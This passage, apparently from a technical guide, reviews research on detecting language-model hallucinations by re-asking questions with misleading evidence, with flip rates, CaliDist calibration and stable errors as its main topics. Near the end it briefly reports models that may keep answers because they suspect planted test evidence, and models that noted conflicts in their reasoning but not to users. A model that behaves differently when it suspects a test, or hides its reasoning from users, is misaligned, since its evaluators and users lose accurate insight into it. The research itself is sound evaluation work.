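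Their results on current models also give some support to the idea that flips track uncertainty. To measure consistency, they collected 21 answers from each model to each of 240 short moral dilemmas. A user's fairly confident opposing opinion raised the flip rate by about 40 percentage points more on dilemmas where at least four of the 21 answers disagreed with the rest than on dilemmas where all 21 agreed. Even where its answers had been unanimous, Claude Sonnet 5 flipped 17.5 points more often than in the control. Huang and Zhang did not treat the dilemmas' consensus labels as the truth, and the models could see their earlier answers, so these figures cannot show whether flips detect errors in a competing-answer test.

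The kind of pushback mattered too. An opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points, but a mild doubt that named no alternative moved it by only 4.7. Across models, the effects of opinions and of doubts had an average rank correlation of −0.01. Flips caused by different forms of evidence therefore shouldn't be combined into one rate unless every question gets the same mixture.

Random sampling creates a further problem, because the original answer may be one the model rarely gives. When Huang and Zhang replayed each model's less common answer, nine of ten models went back to their usual answer more often under the opposing opinion, by 32.5 to 76.8 points. The content of the pushback made little difference. The tester can avoid this problem by drawing several samples and treating the most common answer as the original.

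Subtraction is less reliable for a single answer than for an average over hundreds. With four re-asks under misleading evidence and four under neutral text, one chance flip changes the corrected rate by 0.25. An alternative, which also separates pairs of rates with the same difference, is to ask what share of the holds under neutral text the misleading evidence turned into flips:

corrected rate = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

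where F₀ is the flip rate under neutral text. This gives 0.50 for rates of 0.75 and 0.50, but 0.25 for rates of 0.25 and 0. It assumes that the misleading evidence would also flip the answers that neutral text flips, and it becomes very unstable as F₀ nears 1. The plain rates may still rank answers better than either correction, since flips under neutral text can also be a sign of uncertainty. A trial set with reference answers can show which score works best.

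### How CaliDist combines flips and confidence

A flip rate doesn't include how confident the model was in each answer. CaliDist, a method Jawad and Caragea presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses both the answer changes and the confidence. It multiplies the model's confidence in its original answer by a number between 0 and 1, so the adjusted confidence is never higher than the original.

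Jawad and Caragea call their misleading evidence distractors and use three styles:

- Assertion: a statement such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is…" followed by an option the model did not choose. The program picks the opening at random from twelve, which range from "I vaguely remember the answer is" to "Undoubtedly the answer is".
- Probe: "Do you think the answer could be…?"
- Sample corruption: a misleading sentence inside the question itself. For example, the program can add "This should be the most likely answer" to one of the unchosen options.

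The printed prompts for the assertion and probe styles also include an instruction to treat the hint only as a reference and to rely on the model's own reasoning. This weakens the evidence, which is useful with compliant models. The random openings are less helpful, because one answer may face a hint that begins "Undoubtedly" while another faces one that begins "I vaguely remember".

A question with c options and m distractors for each unchosen option needs

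k = (c − 1) × m

re-asks. A ten-option question with one distractor per option takes nine. The model's confidence can be the probability it gives its answer or the percentage it states. The program then calculates two measures of instability, where p is the original confidence and p′ is the model's confidence in whatever it answers to a re-ask:

μ = (1/k) × Σ p′, counting only the re-asks that flipped;

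δ = |p − average of p′ over all re-asks|.

Prediction instability, μ, is a flip rate in which each flip counts in proportion to the model's confidence in its new answer. Confidence instability, δ, is the distance between the original confidence and the average confidence afterwards. The reliability score combines them:

λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁰, that prevents division by zero.

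Suppose the model's original confidence is 0.80 and it is asked again four times. It changes its answer twice, with confidence 0.6 and 0.5, and keeps it twice, with confidence 0.7 and 0.9.

- μ = (0.6 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.275.
- The average confidence afterwards is 2.7 / 4 = 0.675, so δ = 0.80 − 0.675 = 0.125.
- λ = 0.725 / 0.125 = 5.8.

The program next rescales λ to run from 0 to 10, using the lowest and highest values in a set of 200 labelled examples. An S-shaped curve called a sigmoid turns the rescaled score into the multiplier:

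adjusted confidence = p / (1 + e^(−β(λ − α))).

Here α sets the middle of the curve and β sets its steepness. The program tries 100 values of each on the 200 examples and keeps the pair with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In their worked cases, Jawad and Caragea skip the rescaling and set α to 2 and β to 1. With those values, the multiplier in the example is 0.98, and the confidence drops only from 0.80 to 0.78, although the answer flipped in half of the re-asks. Fitted values of α and β could lower the confidence further.

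### Where the formula breaks down

Suppose another model starts with a confidence of 0.80, flips in every re-ask, and has the same confidence in each new answer. Its flip rate is 1, the worst possible. But μ is 0.80 and δ is 0, so λ is 0.20 / 10⁻¹⁰, or two billion. The formula therefore gives an answer that flipped every time a far higher reliability score than one that flipped half the time.

Jawad and Caragea describe 1 − μ as a gate that brings λ down to zero as μ approaches 1, regardless of what happens to confidence. The gate works only if 1 − μ is small compared with δ. Their algorithm has no separate rule for answers that always flip, and the rescaling doesn't solve the problem. The program takes the limits of the scale from the labelled examples and moves any value outside them to the nearest limit. If the highest λ among those examples is 500, the answer that always flips gets 10,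 the top mark. If the examples include an answer that never flipped and whose confidence did not change at all, the highest λ is ten billion. The answer that always flips then gets 2, and the answer with a λ of 5.8 gets almost exactly 0.

One of the paper's cases shows how sensitive the score is. A model has an original confidence of 0.90, changes its answer every time, and has a confidence of 0.95 in its new answers. CaliDist lowers the original confidence to 0.24, as it should. The other rows below change only the confidence in the new answers.

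| Confidence in the new answers | μ | δ | λ | Adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | one billion | 0.90 |

δ causes the problem because it compares the model's confidence in one answer with its confidence in others. If a model is 90% sure of 1892 and later 90% sure of 1884, δ shows no change even though the answer has changed. Models that state round percentages will often produce such ties. An overconfident model can come close to them even with exact probabilities, since its confidence is always near 1.

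A tester can use the same data more safely by keeping the flip rate and the original confidence as separate inputs instead of dividing by δ. With 200 labelled questions, the tester can fit a logistic regression to estimate a weight for each input.

### What the CaliDist results show

Jawad and Caragea tested CaliDist on seven benchmarks with fixed answer options and 1,000 test examples each. The benchmarks cover logical relations between sentences, paraphrases, topics, common sense and algebra problems. They tested four open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on all seven, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on three. They report that CaliDist reduced the calibration error from 23% to 7% on average. On one benchmark with four options, CaliDist's three re-asks used about a fifth as many tokens as 15 samples.

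Part of that improvement comes from the labelled examples, not the re-asks. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right. Multiplying every confidence by 0.63 brings the calibration error almost to zero without any re-asks. CaliDist's sigmoid can make much the same correction. The resampling methods in the comparison had no labelled examples to learn from. When Jawad and Caragea replaced the fitted α and β with default values, the calibration error rose sharply.

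Methods that learn from the same 200 examples come much closer to CaliDist. On one benchmark of sentence pairs, two such methods had calibration errors of 3.3% and 3.5% with Llama 3.1 8B. CaliDist's error was 2.8%, the same as that of the model's unadjusted confidence. On the paraphrase benchmark, the two methods had errors of 3.7% and 4.3% and CaliDist 2.5%, though the paper's main results list 7.0% for CaliDist with the same model, benchmark and distractor style.

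AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't change when every confidence is multiplied by the same number. Jawad and Caragea report it for Qwen3 8B on four of the benchmarks, using assertions as distractors.

| Benchmark | Unadjusted confidence | Resampling | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between scientific sentences | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
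| Question topics | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrases | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The gains over unadjusted confidence are 4 to 10 points. They must come from the re-asks, because only the re-asks distinguish answers with the same original confidence. Answers that always flip but keep a high λ were therefore too rare to cancel the benefit. Resampling performed close to chance, possibly because Qwen3 gave the same answer almost every time. Even with the gains from re-asking, scores of 0.64 to 0.78 mean that many wrong answers were ranked as safer than right ones.

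μ is also linked to accuracy without the rest of the formula. In the four models that Jawad and Caragea plotted, accuracy was often more than 80–90% for answers with μ of 0.2 or below, and it fell steeply as μ rose.

CaliDist barely improved calibration when the commercial models stated their own confidence. GPT-4o-mini's average calibration error was 11.9% before adjustment and 10.9–12.2% after it, depending on the distractor style. Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 12.7% before and 12.3–13.0% after. On one benchmark, Gemini's error was 22.6% both before adjustment and after it with all three styles, which suggests that CaliDist changed almost none of the scores. With token probabilities, the average error fell from 20.6% to 2.8–4.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 17.5% to 4.3–5.1% for Gemini. The open models improved with stated confidence too, and Llama's average error fell from 18.0% to 9.5–10.0%.

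Open-ended answers have been tested only on a small scale. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with numerical answers, CaliDist had a lower calibration error than resampling. Resampling had the better Brier score, at 7.8 against CaliDist's 14.1 for Llama and 6.9 against 7.2 for Qwen3 (multiplied by 100, lower is better). Jawad and Caragea did not test open questions about facts, such as a painter's birth year, or any of the large models companies released in 2026. They leave open whether large models resist distractors too well for the method to work.

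### Confidence after misleading evidence

Any score that uses the model's confidence after a re-ask assumes that this confidence is still evidence of what the model knows. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, give reasons to doubt this. They took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to include plausible false information. Three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the true passage and 15 with the false one.

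The researchers looked at questions that a model answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage and less than 40% of the time with the false one. All three models appeared more certain of their wrong answers than they had been of their right ones, whereas a cautious model would have become less certain when the passage contradicted its original answer. The change was largest in Gemma 3 12B. In a later test, the uncertainty of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was steadier.

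Two features of the experiment may have strengthened this result. The prompt told the models to answer only from the sources provided, so their certainty may have been about what the passage said. The researchers also measured uncertainty as

K / Σ (a + 1),

where a is the raw score the model gives to each of the K most likely next tokens. Higher raw scores mean lower uncertainty. But adding the same amount to every raw score changes this measure and leaves the model's probabilities exactly as they were.

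Hu and Qu used probabilities and found much the same thing. When one of their six models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92. Their prompt did not tell the models to rely on a source.

High confidence after a flip may therefore show only that the evidence was clear and the model accepted it. In CaliDist, a confident flip raises μ, which correctly lowers the score. But if the original confidence was also 0.92, δ is close to zero and the division removes the penalty. This is most likely with models that are confident before the re-ask and equally confident after it, whichever answer they give.

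If the service reports probabilities for all the options, the tester can instead measure the original answer's average probability across the re-asks, which is closely related to the targeted persuasion score. In the example with two flips and two holds, if the original answer has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 in the re-asks that flipped and 0.7 and 0.9 in those that held, its average is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4, or about 0.58. For the model that flips every time with a confidence of 0.80, the average can be at most 0.20, so this score ranks the two answers in the right order. Without probabilities for all the options, the flip rate alone is safer than a formula that includes the model's confidence in its new answers.

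## Wrong answers that stay the same

A flip rate can flag a wrong answer only if the answer changes. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked, its flip rate is 0, the same as for a fact it has learned well. These misses have at least four causes: a falsehood common in the training data, an error that later training reinforced, a reasoning mistake that the model repeats on every attempt, and training that makes the model reject contrary claims whether or not it has learned the fact.

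### Common falsehoods and prompt multiplicity

Suppose a model answers that the Sahara is the world's largest desert. Antarctica is larger and dry enough to count as a desert, but "Sahara" probably appears as the answer far more often in the model's training data. By the prior-odds rule, a model this confident in its answer may keep it even when the competing answer is true.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, studied which wrong answers persist when the prompt changes but the question doesn't. They call it prompt multiplicity when prompts that give a model similar overall accuracy produce different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions,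 they shuffled the worked examples placed before the question. Ambiguity, their measure for a whole benchmark, is the share of questions on which at least two prompts produce different answers. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 20.1 | 22.9 | 29.0 | 52.3 |
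| Bloom 7.1B | 23.2 | 18.4 | 28.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0 | 21.8 | 34.8 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3 | 17.1 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

Overall accuracy on Med-HALT varied by less than a percentage point between prompts, yet most of the models changed their answers to at least half the questions. The two Llama models were about equally accurate on Med-HALT, but the older one was inconsistent on twice as many questions. A question counts towards ambiguity if even one prompt produces a different answer, so adding prompts can raise ambiguity but not lower it. An ambiguity of 60.5% means that the model changed its answer at least once on 60.5% of the questions, not that it changed its answer 60.5% of the time.

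To classify individual questions, Ganesh and colleagues calculated the chance that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer, and treated 0.8 or more as stable. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while a much larger share of those on Med-HALT were random. This fits the idea that myths in the training data produce stable errors, but the method may explain part of the gap, since shuffling the options could change a model's answers more than shuffling the examples. Med-HALT also had stable errors. Asked about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, whatever the order of the options.

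The researchers then examined four hallucination detectors: perplexity, entropy, surprisal and a version of SelfCheckGPT. For each model, they averaged each detector's scores separately for right and wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across the 16 models. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. The difference in scores between stable and unstable answers was significant at the 5% level in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, compared with only six for right and wrong answers, none of them on TruthfulQA.

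Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors measure consistency, not correctness. Their figures support a weaker claim, because three of the four detectors gave different results for right and wrong answers on each of the other two benchmarks. The test also shows only whether a difference is reliable, not how large it is.

Competing-answer tests were not among the four methods, but the explanation still applies to them. A detector with no outside information can measure only how the model behaves, and a model can behave the same way whether it is right or wrong. The numbers do not apply, because an answer that stays the same when the prompt is reshuffled may still change when the prompt includes misleading evidence. When the researchers added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, many errors that had stayed the same under rewording became unstable. They attribute this to the search step,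 which fetched different passages for different wordings of the same question.

### Errors that later training reinforces

After initial training on text, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. This stage, called post-training, can turn a hesitant guess into a firm answer.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose words had an average probability of at least 95%. Post-training multiplied the number of these errors by 10 to 35, and in Qwen3-8B it rose from 50 to 1,768. When the researchers sampled the post-trained models ten more times on the questions that produced these errors, 68.4% of the errors came back identical every time. The AUROC of semantic entropy,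 which measures how far resampled answers differ in meaning, fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 after it.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights. But in a separate comparison on three models, removing the chat formatting from the prompt eliminated between 49% and 85% of it. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors before post-training. Afterward, it made 637 with the chat format and 108 without it. People normally use these models in the chat format, so a tester will see the higher error count.

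Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked individual false statements through training. In the type of training they studied, a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. The reward makes the whole text more likely in future, including any false statements in the reasoning. For instance, a model asked for the highest mountain might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, take this back, and answer "Mount Everest". Because the answer is right, the training also reinforces the statement about Arizona.

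They trained six open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets. One was TriviaQA, and the other, QuALITY, asks about stories and articles that the models had studied beforehand. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer. It turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. The researchers put these questions to copies of the model saved at nine points, from the start of this training to its end. The memorisation score is

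m = average recall after the reward − recall just before it,

where recall is 1 if the model picks the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. If a model did not pick a statement beforehand but picked it in three of five later copies, the score is 0.6, or 60 points. For comparison, they scored false statements that the models had produced on questions outside the training set.

| Source of the false statements | In rewarded reasoning | Outside the training set |
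|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 5.66 points | 0.47 points |
| TriviaQA | 4.01 points | −0.13 points |
| Average | 4.83 points | 0.17 points |

Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to the scores, which differed by at most 0.18 points in every model. Scores were higher on hard questions, possibly because the training method gives a correct attempt a larger reward when few attempts succeed. A further round of training generally did not erase the false statements. A common penalty for drifting too far from the starting model lowered the QuALITY score by only 0.52 points.

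An increase of about five points is small for any one statement, but 27–55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false one. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that picking a statement from a list doesn't mean the model would produce it unprompted. They also did not try to persuade the models to drop these statements. Their closest test replaced one option with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. The models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward than before. The study therefore identifies a way invented facts could become stable, but does not show how well they would withstand misleading evidence.

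### Reasoning mistakes on every attempt

Suppose a company's revenue rises from 80 million to 100 million, and a model calculates the growth by dividing the increase by 100 instead of 80. It answers 20%, when the correct figure is 25%. Asking again with a note that gives 25% may not change the answer, because the model can repeat the calculation, get 20% again and reject the note. The note contradicts the result but doesn't address the faulty method. For calculated answers, it makes sense to include some misleading evidence with the calculation written out.

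Open models do make errors this stable on financial questions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, FinQA, 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B were wrong and stayed the same in all eight resamples. The figure was 14% for Gemma 2 9B and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Science questions show the same pattern. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples for each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, though only two or three people tried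 each question on average.

These figures don't separate reasoning mistakes from memorised falsehoods. Some of the agreement also came from the models' preference for certain option positions, which Ding detected by shuffling the options. But among the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers with at least 80% agreement, written reasoning lowered the error rate from 39% to 28%.

Jawad and Caragea expect faulty reasoning to produce answers that are "shaken but stubborn", meaning that the answer stays the same while the model's confidence in it shifts. If so, a tester with access to the model's probabilities could catch some errors that the flip rate misses. This might not catch the error in the revenue example, because a model that gets 20% again may be as confident as before.

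### Models that reject any contrary claim

A developer who wants a model to resist misinformation or pushy users might reward it for keeping its answer when the prompt contradicts it. If the reward doesn't depend on whether the original answer was right, the model can learn to keep guesses as consistently as facts. It would then still give 1892 as Brandauer's birth year when the catalogue, the obituary and the auction record all contradicted it.

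Prompts can make a model more stable without adding to its knowledge, as Jeripity Venkata's instruction to rely on its own knowledge did for Claude. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, similarly found that telling three open models to check for missing evidence made their internal activity less sensitive to small random disturbances. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured sensitivity fell from 16.97 to 10.15. Okutomi warns that this greater stability is not evidence of better calibration. The control question about an invented person can also reveal blanket resistance.

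Current leading models are far from resisting every misleading prompt. *When Context Misleads* (2026) scores them on a benchmark of such prompts, where a higher score means more resistance.

| Model | Resistance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.6% |

Much of the misleading material in this benchmark consists of worked examples, so the scores may not predict how a model treats a forged catalogue entry. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) used documents that conflict with what the models had learned. GPT and Claude models kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. Taken together, the models gave the document's answer in most cases on every dataset except one, whose claims were openly contrary to fact.

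A resistant model produces fewer false alarms but possibly more misses, so a high resistance score doesn't indicate that the competing-answer test will work well on it. The score measures how often a model resists, but the test works only if the model resists more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

A model might also keep its answer because it suspects that someone planted the evidence to test it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, models that pointed out a conflict between the document and their own knowledge were much more likely to keep their own answer. Suspecting a test is different from noticing a conflict, but it could have the same effect. A tester can look for such remarks in both the reasoning and the final reply. Gemini and the open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in their explanation to the user, where Claude mentioned it far more often.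 A tester can also compare the model's answers on planted documents with its answers on real documents that contain genuine mistakes.

### Other signs of a confident error

In *Beyond Output Confidence*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the term outside-boundary confidence for false answers that a model gives with high certainty beyond the limits of its knowledge. They argue that output probability alone can't identify these answers, and propose a second measure, Answer-level Intrinsic Cognition (AIC), which is how stable the answer stays when the same input is run through the model several times with some randomness. They combine AIC with ordinary output uncertainty in a score meant to separate a model that is unsure within the limits of its knowledge from one that is confident outside them.

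On three question-answering benchmarks, the combined score consistently outperformed strong methods that used uncertainty alone, with larger gains on sets of hallucinations constructed to be difficult. AIC still depends on instability, though. It can detect a confident guess that varies between runs, but a myth the model has learned as firmly as a fact should look stable on both measures.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for fragility deeper inside the model. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the question, then compare two gradients, g without the noise and g′ with it. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to the weights that would make the answer more likely. Their score is

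S = size of g × (1 − similarity in direction between g and g′).

The idea is that a fact learned from many different texts has broad support in the weights, while a memorised error has narrow support that noise can disturb. The score reportedly detects confident errors better than entropy does. Computing it requires access to the model's weights, so it won't work with most commercial services.

Okutomi also added noise to questions but found no clear difference in sensitivity between confident errors and confident right answers. The largest gap was about 0.13 standard deviations. This is weak evidence against Liew and colleagues, because the right and wrong answers came from GPT-4.1 mini, while sensitivity was measured on three other models.

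Comparing a model's answers with a second model's can sometimes expose errors that the first model makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made one. The comparison should work least well on popular myths, because different models can learn them from the same texts. Ding found that two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance.

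### Measuring the share of stable errors

Misses do little harm if most of a model's errors are guesses. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the test flags all the unstable errors and nothing else. If 10% of the errors are stable, the test passes 820 answers, of which 20 (2.4%) are wrong. If 60% are stable, it passes 920, of which 120 (13%) are wrong. Both rates are below the original 20%, but only the first might be low enough to rely on.

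The share of wrong answers that stay the same varies widely, even between models of similar size. In the financial experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 69.9% of the questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.1%. Stable errors made up about 63% of Qwen's mistakes but only about an eighth of Llama's, so a test that relies on instability is less suited to Qwen, even though Qwen was more accurate.

This problem may get worse as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that unstable errors became much rarer as models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families grew, while stable errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Stable errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

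In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) measured how persistent wrong answers are. They reworded each question up to 30 times, varied the instructions and sampling settings, and sorted wrong answers by whether any version produced the right one. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with ten rewordings.

| Result across all versions of the question | Answer only | One prompt allows "I don't know" |
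|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, but unsure at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Never right and never unsure | 36% | 4% |

Allowing "I don't know" therefore exposed most of the persistent errors without putting misleading evidence in the context. The detectors that use uncertainty missed half of the remaining 4%. When Okutomi let GPT-4.1 mini decline to answer 532 yes-or-no questions, confident errors fell from 21.1% to 2.8% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 63.9% to 31.8%.

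The 36% is not the share of errors that a competing-answer test would miss. A model that answers 1892, 1884 and 1901 to three versions of a question is never right, but its answer keeps changing. A model that gives the same wrong answer to nine versions and the right one to the tenth falls into the first row of the table, although its error is stable enough for the test to miss. Such cases were common. For at least half the questions in that row, the models were right in no more than about one version in six.

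A tester can adapt the method to count what matters for the test:

1. Collect questions with reference answers from the intended use, and find the ones the model gets wrong.
2. Ask each of these in about ten rewordings at temperature zero. Kim and colleagues found that ten gave nearly the same classification as 30.
3. Count the errors where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.
4. Run the competing-answer test on all the errors and count those that hold. This is the actual miss rate, and step 3 shows how many of the misses also survive rewording.
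5. Repeat the original questions with permission to say "I don't know", including those the model got right, to see what abstention would catch and what it would cost.

Small samples give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If a model answers 200 questions with 80% accuracy, the tester has 40 wrong answers to study. If 12 of them stay the same, the miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 44%.

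## Right answers that change

A model can also change its right answers, and each one that the test flags is a false alarm. False alarms can outnumber the errors the test finds, because a good model gives far more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and the test flags 20% of those and 60% of the wrong ones. It flags 240 answers in total, 180 of which are right.

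### 995 answers and a unanimous crowd

In a pilot experiment for *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters questions from three public datasets, 30 times each. They kept the 995 questions that the model answered correctly every time, so resampling would have given them all a perfect score. They then asked these questions again with a made-up discussion in the prompt, in which other AI systems all confidently gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

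In one case, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It switched to Jacob Palis when the other systems agreed on Palis.

The losses in the main tests were much smaller, mostly between 10% and 35%. The paper's appendix gives one reason: in the pilot, every other system supported the same wrong answer, whereas the main results come from prompts with a single piece of interfering text. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Xu and colleagues raised the number of opposing voices from one to ten in the main tests, the same model still got 60% right on its more fragile facts and 80% on its sturdier ones. The appendix doesn't say how many systems were in the pilot. The questions may also have differed, since the researchers rewrote the main-test questions to have one answer that could not change over time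 but don't mention doing this for the pilot. The 33.8% shows how bad the problem can get, but it is a poor estimate of an ordinary false-alarm rate.

### Wrong answers and true distractions

The main tests used 2,000 questions about science, arts and culture, social science and sport. Each question had a plausible wrong answer close to the right one, such as Leibniz instead of Newton. Xu and colleagues promoted the wrong answer in four ways.

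| Who supplies the text | Direct conflict | True but distracting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI systems | They give the wrong answer to the question. | They state true facts about the person or thing in the wrong answer. |
| A source | It states facts about the right answer, but with the wrong name in place of the right one. | It states true facts about the person or thing in the wrong answer. |

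The source could be an anonymous post on a conspiracy forum, a popular technology blog, or a biography supposedly published in *Nature*. In the direct-conflict version with other AI systems, the prompt told the model to give its own best answer based on its training.

Competing-answer tests normally use statements that directly conflict with the model's answer, but the distracting facts also changed answers. One question asked which queen founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii with King Kamehameha IV in 1859, and the model answered Queen Emma in every sample. When the prompt also included another participant's remark that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, the model named Queen Victoria as the founder. The remark was true and irrelevant, so mentioning her name seems to have been enough to change the answer. This is another reason to keep plausible answers out of neutral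 control prompts.

### Neighbor-Consistency Belief

Xu and colleagues think such answers are fragile because the model learned them as isolated facts. The same model said "No" when they asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), measures how well a model answers questions related to the original one:

NCB = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

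Here p₀ is the share of samples in which the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for m related questions. Some related questions ask about an attribute of the right answer, some ask about a consequence of it, and some ask the model to pick it out from similar options. A language model wrote them, and the researchers kept only those that passed automatic checks and that at least two of three experts approved. This left about eight per original question.

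Suppose a model always answers the original question correctly, and answers four related ones correctly in 100%, 90%, 80% and 20% of samples. The product of the four shares is 0.144, and the NCB is its fourth root, 0.62, compared with an ordinary average of 0.73. One low share reduces the score sharply, and a related question that the model never gets right makes it zero.

The researchers justify the formula with Bayes' rule. A model with connected knowledge should answer nearly all the related questions correctly, while a model that memorised one isolated fact should do little better than guess. Many right answers are therefore evidence of connected knowledge. The argument assumes that a model with only an isolated fact will answer related questions poorly, so support for the score has to come from the experiments.

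NCB requires reference answers to the original question and all the related ones, so it can't replace a competing-answer test when those answers don't exist. It also takes more than 100 samples per question. A check that takes less computation, which Xu and colleagues did not try, is to see whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. If the model answers that Brandauer was born in 1892, a tester could ask how old she turned in 1910 and whether she was born before 1890. Inconsistent answers would suggest a guess, though a model could also give consistent answers that are false.

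### What made right answers more or less stable

For each of four models, Xu and colleagues took the facts the model had answered correctly in every sample and compared the 35% with the lowest NCB scores to the 35% with the highest. The table shows the percentage of accuracy lost when other AI systems interfered, with low-scoring facts first. Accuracy started at 99% or more, so these figures are almost the same as the drop in percentage points.

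| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 / 16.0 | 31.6 / 20.4 | 23.0 / 15.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8 / 17.6 | 27.7 / 19.1 | 16.0 / 9.6 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 22.6 / 11.3 | – | 15.4 / 6.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 / 18.7 | 33.0 / 23.6 | 17.9 / 12.4 |

Right answers changed more often for low-scoring facts in every case, but many changed for high-scoring facts too. Part of the gap may be because the high-scoring facts are better known. Another model rated them as easier and more popular, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the low-scoring facts. The figures also exclude refusals. Qwen3 Thinking refused more often on low-scoring facts, so its losses there would be larger if refusals counted as flips.

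When six other systems all gave the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy was 62% on low-scoring facts and 81% on high-scoring ones, compared with 97% and 98% when none did. Accuracy was markedly higher when one of the six gave the right answer than when all six were wrong, wherever the right answer appeared in the list. Xu and colleagues compare this to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people resisted a mistaken group more easily if one other person disagreed with it. For a tester, this means unanimous evidence is much stronger than a large majority and more likely to overturn right answers.

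Written reasoning increased the losses of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 but made little difference to Qwen3 when other systems interfered. But when the interference came from a source, reasoning raised Qwen3's loss on high-scoring facts from 14.6% to 33.9%. Testers therefore can't assume that reasoning will prevent false alarms.

Reflection, a second turn in which the model reconsiders its reply, worked better. It reduced the loss in every row of the table, although it made Qwen2.5 slightly worse when the interference came from a source. But all the original answers in this experiment were right, so returning to them always counted as an improvement. If reflection also makes a model return to wrong answers, the test will have fewer false alarms but miss more hallucinations. A tester should try reflection on both right and wrong answers before adding it to the re-ask.

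Low-scoring facts remained more fragile than high-scoring ones across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap showed no clear trend with model size.

### False alarms or brittle knowledge

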